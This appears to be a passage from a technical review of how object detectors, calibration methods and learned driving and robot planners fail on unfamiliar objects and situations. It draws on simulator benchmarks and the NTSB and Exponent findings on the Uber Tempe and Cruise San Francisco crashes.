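| Faster R-CNN | road scenes | very different | about 5% | about 95% |
| YOLOv8 | road scenes | very different | about 6% | about 94% |
| RT-DETR | road scenes | very different | 29% | 71% |

The detectors more often gave unknown objects the label of a known class when they resembled it, and more often drew no usable box around unusual objects. The three detectors trained on road scenes were almost equally accurate on familiar objects, with average precision between 31 and 33 out of 100, but RT-DETR put known labels on about five times as many unknown objects as the other two.

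The unknown objects came from general photo collections and included things like camels, so these percentages are not failure rates for real roads. The percentages also depend on the threshold, since a lower one would leave fewer objects without a box.

However, lowering the threshold also lets in boxes with nothing in them. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) found that a standard detector's confidence scores for unknown objects largely overlapped with its scores for background. On a measure of the distance between two sets of scores, the scores for known objects were 0.530 from those for background, while the scores for unknown objects were only 0.126 away.

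Zhang and colleagues added a small module that estimates whether a box contains an object of any kind. Their system found 39.2% of the 1,853 unknown objects in their test, the best result of the methods they compared. It found 48.1% on an earlier version of nearly the same images, in which annotators had marked only 433 unknown objects, so incomplete labels can make a detector look better than it is. They note that deployed vehicles often compensate with redundant sensors and cautious fallbacks such as emergency stops. For example, a laser scanner may register an obstacle that the camera's detector has missed.

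### Calibration holds only for the data it was measured on

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls a model well calibrated if its confidence approximately matches how often it is right. Such a model is right on about 97% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.97, but a poorly calibrated model may be right more or less often than that.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) uses a common measure called the expected calibration error. To calculate it, developers group test images by the model's confidence and find the difference between average confidence and the share of correct labels in each group. They average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

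Suppose the cart's 2,000 test images fall into two groups, with four errors in total as before. At a new site, 200 of 2,000 images show a person. The model has no correct label for these images. It labels 150 of them with a confidence of 0.9995 and the other 50 with a confidence of 0.97.

| Confidence | Old yard: images | Old yard: correct | New site: images | New site: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
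| 0.9995 | 1,900 | 99.95% | 1,860 | 91.9% |
| 0.97 | 100 | 97% | 140 | 62.1% |

The calibration error rises from almost 0 to about 0.10, although the model has not changed. Calibration depends on the mix of images as well as the model, so a new mix can make it worse.

Temperature scaling cannot fix this overconfidence in advance. It divides the model's raw scores by a number that developers choose to make confidence match accuracy on familiar images. In the old yard the two already match, so the best divisor is 1, which leaves the model's high confidence scores for the people unchanged.

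Researchers have disagreed about how well calibrated networks are even on familiar data. According to *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), a 2017 study found the networks of its time poorly calibrated, while a 2021 study argued that newer ones were calibrated. The answer depends partly on the network's design and the dataset. For the cart, good calibration on familiar data would be only weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar inputs. Rashid and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with increasingly severe corruption, and calibration got worse fastest for the normally trained model.

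### Training a model to be less confident

Hein and colleagues proposed filling half of each training batch with random noise images and adding a term to the loss that penalised high confidence on them. A stronger version searched around each noise image for the variant that the classifier was most confident about and penalised its confidence on that one. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifier.

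| Test images | Normal training | Stronger noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The method did not reduce accuracy, and it worked very well on noise and house numbers. It made no real difference on CIFAR-100, the images most like the training data. A person in the cart's yard looks much more like a cone in the same yard than like noise, so the developers should expect little help from the method. The theorem still applied, and scaled noise still reached 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

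Real photographs of other things make better counterexamples than noise. In outlier exposure, developers train the model to split its confidence evenly across its classes when shown such photographs. They can instead add a "none of these" class and use the photographs as its examples. Rashid and colleagues compared the two methods, using 300,000 assorted images as outliers. They set each method to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted, averaged over six test collections.

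| Training method | Familiar data: CIFAR-10 | Familiar data: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| "None of these" class | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Rashid and colleagues' version of the extra class | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Their version calculates the extra class's raw score from the squares of the features. Far from the data, these squares grow faster than the plain sums used for the other scores, so "none of these" eventually gets the highest score. When the CIFAR-10 model was tested on extremely distant inputs, this version accepted none of them, the ordinary extra class accepted 20% on average, with large differences between training runs, and outlier exposure accepted all of them.

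These are large improvements, but they were measured on small images, and some of the test sets, such as noise, were easy. A large, varied set of photographs would probably include people, which would give the cart a better chance of labelling a person "none of these".

But a model with an extra class can mistake a familiar object for an outlier when the object looks different. A cone under snow may resemble the outliers more than it resembles a cone in sunshine. In the tests on corrupted photographs, calibration deteriorated almost as fast with the ordinary "none of these" class as with normal training, and it deteriorated least with outlier exposure.

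Taha and colleagues dropped the list of object types and trained a detector to label objects "harmful" if they lay in a zone ahead of the vehicle and "harmless" otherwise. The zone's length in metres is twice the vehicle's speed in metres per second plus a minimum safe distance, so for the cart at 3 metres per second it would be 6 metres plus that minimum. They report that the detector also worked on new kinds of object in a driving simulator. But it learned to draw boxes by training on a fixed set of objects, so it could still miss something unusual.

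Another approach, called an ensemble, is to train several models and average their softmax scores. If six of ten models give the worker a "cone" score of 0.99 and the other four give 0.01, the average is 0.60, low enough to trigger a stop. If all ten have learned to call orange things cones, the average stays at 0.99. Hein and colleagues, citing a medical-imaging study, wrote that ensembles help calibration on familiar data but cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Rashid and colleagues, however, list them among the methods that have improved such detection. Whether an ensemble detects a new input probably depends on how differently its models have learned to treat it, and training them from different random seeds doesn't guarantee that they will differ.

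Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, let developers write the list of classes in words. Usually, the model scores an image against each description, and softmax compares the scores. If the list contains only "a traffic cone" and "an empty road", the model can still assign high confidence to one of them when the image shows a person. Developers can add "a person" to the list without collecting any pictures, which makes a known gap much easier to close. Montoya and colleagues did not include these models in their 2025 tests but suggested them for future work.

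## How do current driving and robot models behave on things they never saw?

The cone cart fails because its classifier mislabels a person. Researchers can use a simulator to test whether recognising everything correctly is enough for a vehicle to cope with new situations. The simulator stores the type and position of every object and can pass them straight to the planner.

### A planner that does not need to see

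*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a planner of this kind for CARLA, the standard simulator in academic driving research. The planner receives a simple map of the road and, for each nearby object, the class (vehicle, pedestrian, traffic light and so on), the speed, and a box that gives the object's true position, size and direction. It gets no camera images. It learned by imitation from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that also reads the simulator's true state.

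The planner does well on standard tests. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, its driving score was 92.4 out of 100, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite. (The driving score is the share of the route that the vehicle completes, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and broken traffic rules.)

The researchers then edited a scene in which a construction site, a large warning sign with cones behind it, blocks the lane. PlanT 2.0 still swerved when they moved the whole site to the opposite lane or to the right of the planner's lane. When they removed the cones and left the sign in the lane, the planner did not react.

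The planner received a map of the road and the exact positions of the sign and every cone, which was enough to work out whether the site was in the way. The errors therefore came from what it had learned to do with that input, not from perception. Construction sites in CARLA hardly vary, and they were the only source of static obstacles in the planner's training data. A rule like "change lanes when there are cones ahead" fits such data as well as "change lanes when something blocks the lane". The edits suggest that PlanT 2.0 had learned something closer to the cone rule, a shortcut like the one the network learned in the stars and moons example.

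PDM-Lite pulls out around an obstacle only when no traffic is coming, so in its recordings a vehicle that has turned towards the other lane always has a clear road. The researchers also took scenes with oncoming traffic and rotated the planner's vehicle by hand. Once it was turned by around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. As with the dashboard light and the brake, the model treated a consequence of the expert's decision as the reason for it.

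In another scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the vehicle. PlanT 2.0 correctly planned to go slower the closer it got to the car, but at less than 6 metres it planned to drive on at 36 km/h, because the parked car had never pulled out that late in training. The training recordings also contained no crashes, and the planner often kept accelerating after a collision.

One failure did come from missing information, because the planner's input leaves out roadside fences. When oncoming cars strayed into its lane on narrow rural roads, the planner moved over and hit the fence. Gerstenecker and colleagues blame most of the other failures on the training data and on PDM-Lite's rigid behavior, so they expect camera-based models trained in CARLA to have similar problems. But they warn that some of the failures may be specific to that simulator.

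### The same road with one thing changed

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, also tested camera-based models, using 100 pairs of simulated routes. The first route in each pair is a standard CARLA scenario or an uneventful drive. The second has the same location, road and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with a deer. If a model does worse on the second route, the change is very probably the reason. The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario. The routes average 219 metres so that each tests a single event. The researchers ran every model three times with different random seeds.

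The table shows the success rate, which is the share of routes that a model solves correctly.

| Model | Input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
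| TransFuser++ | camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | true state of the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned models fell by 22.8% on average relative to their original rates, or about 15 percentage points. SimLingo's rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% of its original rate.

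PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned models on ordinary routes, but also the largest relative drop on the changed routes. There it did worse than TransFuser++, which had to work out the scene from a camera and a laser scanner. Orion had the smallest relative drop, but this is less impressive because it already failed nearly half of the ordinary routes.

The rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, lost only 1.8%, which shows that a vehicle can solve the changed routes if it is given the position of everything. The researchers had extended PDM-Lite's rules to cover the new scenarios, so this result does not show that hand-written rules generalise better than learned models.

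### New actions are harder than new objects

To find which changes lowered performance most, the researchers looked at the four models that did well on ordinary routes. They combined the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which stays close to the lower of the two. It is zero if no run succeeds, even if the vehicle drove most of the route without trouble. The table shows the relative change in this mean.

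| What the changed route required | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering around new obstacles | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Braking for new objects | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Ignoring harmless distractions | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

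**New behaviour.** In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the vehicle has to stop and wait 60 seconds until they disappear. The training data contained only obstacles that a vehicle could drive around. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% here even though it was given the position of every object. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%, but it did not stop reliably either. In one run it detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed.

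A more extreme version puts a large wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture and identified a car in it. The photograph does not fully explain the failures, because one wall in five showed no road, and TransFuser++ has a laser scanner that measures distance regardless of what is printed on a surface.

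SimLingo did particularly badly when a small group of people walked along its lane. It should have followed them at a safe distance or overtaken them safely. Instead, it slowed down but came too close and collided in 87% of cases, and its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. The model's written descriptions of its driving often mentioned a car or cyclist ahead that did not exist. It had learned to follow vehicles, but this did not carry over properly to people on foot.

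For these three scenarios, the matching ordinary route has nothing in the way, so the fall reflects both the effect of novelty and the difference between an empty road and a difficult one. However, the vehicle mainly had to slow down or stop, which all four models usually manage when a pedestrian crosses in front of them.

**Steering around new obstacles.** The researchers put unfamiliar objects in the lane, many of them from the same graphics library as CARLA's usual obstacles. The models' scores dropped to between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one example, TransFuser++ did not draw a box around a large obstacle that was plainly visible in its laser data.

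Small changes to construction sites could be just as damaging. With the cones removed and the warning sign left in place, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, which confirms in actual driving the reliance on cones suggested by the edited scenes. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo's score fell only from 76 to 56 in that test. Checking TransFuser++ for PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones would therefore have missed its reliance on the sign.

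**Braking for new objects.** The models did much better when the action was familiar and only the object was new. When animals replaced pedestrians, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded correctly more often to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to detect the long-legged animals as pedestrians and draw its box around their legs. This mistake is harmless because the vehicle should brake for both animals and pedestrians, whereas the cone cart's error is dangerous because cones and people call for different actions.

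Snow, stickers and other coverings on stop signs made no difference to three of the four models, but SimLingo's violations rose from 6% to 33% of the scenarios. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo collided more often when an ordinary car, instead of an emergency vehicle, drove through a junction without the right of way, apparently because only emergency vehicles had done this in training.

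The models mostly drove on as they should past harmless distractions such as crowds on the pavement, construction sites in other lanes and printed pictures of a child. PlanT 2.0 was the exception, steering wide around a single mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed without leaving its lane.

With 100 pairs divided among 17 classes, each class has only about six changed routes, so the figures for single scenarios are much less certain than the averages. The tests also ran in CARLA, a simulator with only moderately realistic graphics. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world, and they do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. "Necessary" may be too strong, since a vehicle trained on real roads could fail in CARLA simply because the simulator looks unfamiliar.

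### Does more data or pretraining close the gap?

A vision-language model's pretraining data probably includes many pictures of hay bales, walls and people walking along roads. Fail2Drive's rules allow such pretraining. Yet SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, had a larger relative fall in performance than any other model that drives from sensors. Orion had the smallest fall but a low success rate. These results show that pretraining alone is not enough to prevent a fall in performance, but they cannot isolate its effect because the models also differ in their cameras, design and training data.

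Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, tested whether SimLingo drives better when it describes the scene in words before acting. They ran the model repeatedly on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, with and without the text. Writing the text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, worsened it on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small additional network, called BLUE, to decide from moment to moment whether SimLingo should write anything. This raised the success rate on Bench2Drive from 67.3% to 76.2%. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, the success rate rose from 55.0% to 59.0%, but it also rose on the ordinary routes, so the relative drop from ordinary to changed routes stayed almost the same. Both versions use the same pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much pretraining helps.

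Newer models do better on Fail2Drive. The table shows the success rates that Ling and colleagues collected. It includes TransFuser++, the best sensor-based model in the original test, for comparison.

| Model | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
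| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The best result on the changed routes, whose scenarios the models had not trained on, rose from 61.1% to 75.0%, but most of that gain came with better driving in general. BridgeDrive's success rate was 20 percentage points lower on changed routes than on ordinary ones, a slightly larger drop than that of the older TransFuser++. Its failure rate rose fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while TransFuser++'s less than doubled. BridgeDrive's performance on ordinary routes is therefore a worse guide to how it handles changed ones than TransFuser++'s is.

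TFv6 and BridgeDrive have similar success rates but fail differently. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked a car on each side of a simulated road and narrowed the gap between the two until it closed. They counted a gap as blocked if it was narrower than 2.30 metres, the width of the car plus its mirrors and a safety margin. In 12 runs at blocked gaps, TFv6 and TransFuser++ always stopped and HiP-AD stopped 11 times. BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped, and BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. The usual driving score can reward pushing through, because it gets the model further along the route. SimLingo averaged 52.2 at the blocked gaps, compared with about 38 to 41 for the models that stopped every time.

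Models that stopped for parked cars usually failed to stop for moving ones. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, each model met 29 gaps that were too short to cross safely. TFv6 waited at 6 of them, BridgeDrive at 3, and the other learned models at none. The rule-based expert waited at 13.

The same team also found that the models generalised well to new objects. They placed 14 objects at the roadside, including a trampoline, a barbecue grill and a playground slide, each reaching half a metre into the lane but leaving plenty of room to pass. All five learned models in this test passed 12 of the objects without contact in every run. TFv6 did not drive past a vending machine or a plastic chair in two of three runs with each object, and BridgeDrive hesitated too long at the vending machine in two of three runs.

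When a vending machine stood in a narrower road that still left the car room to pass, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo hit it in all 36 runs, as did PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert that TFv6 and BridgeDrive had learned to copy. These two models may have learned the mistake from the expert, in which case more recordings of the same expert would not help. But copying the expert cannot fully explain the collisions. Ling and colleagues list PDM-Lite as the source of TransFuser++'s training data too, yet TransFuser++ hit the machine only three times, mostly because it did not try to pass.

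The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained a second version of PlanT 2.0 without any driving from Town13, the simulated town where they tested it, and repeated other samples to keep the dataset the same size. The score on long routes through Town13, adjusted for route length, fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the data, so the drop may have come from losing the town itself or the variety that its roads added.

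General-purpose models may be more useful as a check on the driving model than as a part of it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) leaves the driving model unchanged and uses fixed rules to check each path it proposes against a separate assessment of the scene. If no path passes, Anthropic's Opus 5, a general vision-language model, chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or going around the obstacle. On Fail2Drive, this improved all three driving models tested, with larger gains in driving score on the changed routes. It also almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases the vehicle avoided a collision but got stuck. The system also used detectors that its developers had trained for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the general model's knowledge accounts for only part of the improvement.

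### Planners in new cities

CARLA's scenarios are artificial, but other tests use recordings of real traffic. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took planners built on nuPlan, a collection of driving recordings from American cities and Singapore, and tested them on traffic that drones had filmed in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The 1,182 new scenarios contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than the nuPlan ones. Like PlanT 2.0, the planners receive object positions instead of camera images.

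The overall score, out of 100, combines safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. For the new scenarios, the last two columns show how often the vehicle avoided causing a collision and how far it got compared with the human driver in the recording.

| Planner | Built from | nuPlan | New scenarios | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89% | 50% |
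| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86% | 36% |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 79% | 49% |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89% | 83% |
| Human drivers (recorded) | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 100% | 99% |

The scores of the three planners that learned by imitation fell by about 60%, and the Diffusion Planner's score fell by 76% in Munich. PDM-Closed, which uses hand-written rules, dropped by 48%. This is a fairer measure of how such rules perform in unfamiliar conditions than the 1.8% drop in Fail2Drive, because nobody had extended PDM-Closed's rules for the new cities. CaRL's score fell by 23%.

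CaRL leads mostly because it makes more progress. It caused collisions in the same share of scenarios as PDM-Closed, but PDM-Closed often waited where CaRL found a way through. In these tests, the other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the planner did. When the surrounding vehicles could react, CaRL still had the highest score, 70.3 against PLUTO's 63.0, but it avoided at-fault collisions in only 84% of scenarios, compared with 90% for PDM-Closed and 89% for PLUTO.

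The old and new scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers loosened several limits for the new cities. For example, a vehicle could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area without a violation, instead of 0.3. Under the original limits, the human drivers would have scored about 65 instead of 90. Looser limits can only raise a planner's score, so the planners' scores would probably have fallen further under the original ones.

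The researchers also disturbed the steering and acceleration to see how well the planners recovered, which tests for the compounding errors that imitation learning is prone to. With strong disturbances lasting about half a second each, CaRL's score on the familiar nuPlan scenarios fell from 93.9 to 87.1. PDM-Closed's score fell to 70.5, PLUTO's to 63.4, the Diffusion Planner's to 52.9 and PlanTF's to 42.7. In one run, the Diffusion Planner drifted across the lane for several seconds and ended up in oncoming traffic.

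CaRL learned by trial and error in the simulator, so it had practised recovering from its own mistakes. That probably explains why it resisted the disturbances. It may also have done better in the new cities because it was rewarded in training for progress, safety and comfort, which closely matches what the benchmark measures. Canevaro and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and CaRL was the only reinforcement-learning planner they tested.

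### A warehouse robot before and after extra training

Robots have the same problem deciding when to go and when to stop. Bulat and colleagues used a simulator to test X-Mobility, a model that takes in a wheeled warehouse robot's sensor data and controls its movements. The robot was about half a metre wide. Obstacles left a single gap in the aisle ahead, which was sometimes too narrow for the robot, but the next aisle was always open.

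The released version of the model passed without contact in 40 of the 115 runs where the gap was wide enough, and it did not try the open aisle in any run. When heavy slabs or ordinary warehouse stock were in the way, it never stopped at a blocked gap. With stacks of cartons, it stopped in all 15 runs where the gap was blocked, but it also waited in most of the runs where it could have got through, so it was probably reacting more to the cartons than to the width of the gap.

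The researchers then trained the model further on demonstrations with the slabs and the stock, and kept the cartons for testing. The retrained robot passed cleanly in every run where the gap was wide enough, including all 35 such runs with cartons, so it had generalised to an object missing from the extra training. But it no longer stopped at any blocked gap, and it ran into the cartons in all 15 runs where the earlier version had waited. A second version, in which the researchers retrained only the part of the network that chooses the actions, also failed to stop at any blocked gap. A developer who counted only clean passages would have seen the fully retrained robot improve from 40 out of 115 to all 115.

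## What did investigators find after real failures on the road?

Researchers can rerun a simulated scene with one object changed, but investigators of a crash on a public road have only one run to study, and they must reconstruct it mostly from the vehicle's own recordings. Two crashes, one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 and the other a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, left records detailed enough to follow almost moment by moment. Two recalls from 2026 come with far less detail, but they concern robotaxis in service now. These cases don't show how often driverless vehicles fail, which would require crash rates for whole fleets.

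### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a US federal agency that investigates accidents and does not assign blame.)

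The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar (laser scanner). It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. Even gentle braking from there would have stopped the car in time.

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and the label determined what goal it gave the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, a record of where it had been. An object labelled "other" got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

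Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's tracking history. Without a history it could not tell that the woman was moving, so after a new label it usually predicted that she would stay still. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software built up a new history, but it treated her as a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. She was actually walking across that lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until the last 1.5 seconds.

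| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (from radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
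| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | operator takes the steering wheel |

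Like the cone cart, the software planned at 1.5 seconds to steer around an obstacle that it predicted would stay still. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass her.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or by exceeding a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 5 metres per second cubed.

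In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not warn the operator when this delay began.

After the one-second delay, the car braked up to the two limits if that was enough to avoid the collision. If it was not, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the software planned only gradual braking. The recordings do not show whether the car had begun this braking before the operator grabbed the wheel. Most of the speed it had lost by then came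 from slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction.

Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much if the limits had stayed. At the jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within both limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Without the jerk limit, the same calculation gives about 18 mph. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake harder still, averaging 9 metres per second squared on that stretch of road.

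The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17, usually by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

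### Data, design and supervision

The evidence that a gap in training data caused the crash is thin. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and its design made no provision for jaywalkers. Yet the same investigation describes a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software assigned them no goal, but it could predict their path from their observed speed as long as it kept labelling them pedestrians. It could therefore apply that label outside a crosswalk, so the missing provision does not fully explain why it never applied it to her. The training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles, but this is a guess because the NTSB's technical report does not describe those data.

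A later test shows that the sensors had captured enough information to identify the woman in time to brake. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. But Uber ran the test itself. The new version also contained many changes, and the result does not show which of them mattered.

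Uber had many chances to collect examples of jaywalkers if its training data lacked them. Its test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course where motorised dummies represented pedestrians, including jaywalkers, although its software was not designed to handle jaywalking.

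The design assumptions are much better documented. Engineers chose to drop an object's tracking history when its label changed, to treat unknown objects as stationary, to assume pedestrians would cross only near crosswalks, and to leave emergencies to the operator. A more accurate classifier would have made the first two choices matter less often, but any classifier will sometimes change the label of a person who is still walking. Before resuming tests in December 2018, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and limited its test vehicles to 25 mph.

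The third failure was in supervision. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last long glance down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. A few nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes like the pedestrian's from 194 metres away. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact.

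Uber had made such inattention more likely to go unnoticed. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test vehicle from two employees to one so that it could run more vehicles. A camera filmed the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB listed these weaknesses as contributing causes, along with the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

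Blaming the operator more than the software makes sense for a vehicle under development, because everyone involved expected the software to fail sometimes. When it did, the risk to the public depended on the backups. In Tempe, the factory braking was off, the second employee was gone and the remaining one was not watching.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and later published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) pieces together a timeline from this analysis and a law firm's report on how Cruise handled the aftermath.

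The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove straight across the junction. The woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
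|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | – | The paths predicted for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | – | Continuous tracking of her ends |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
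| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her; the software classes this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | – | Wheel slip makes the software end the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi comes to a final stop |

The robotaxi recognised the pedestrian, began tracking her more than 38 seconds before it hit her, and correctly predicted that she would cross its lane. Cruise stressed this in its summary of Exponent's findings and described the first impact as unavoidable.

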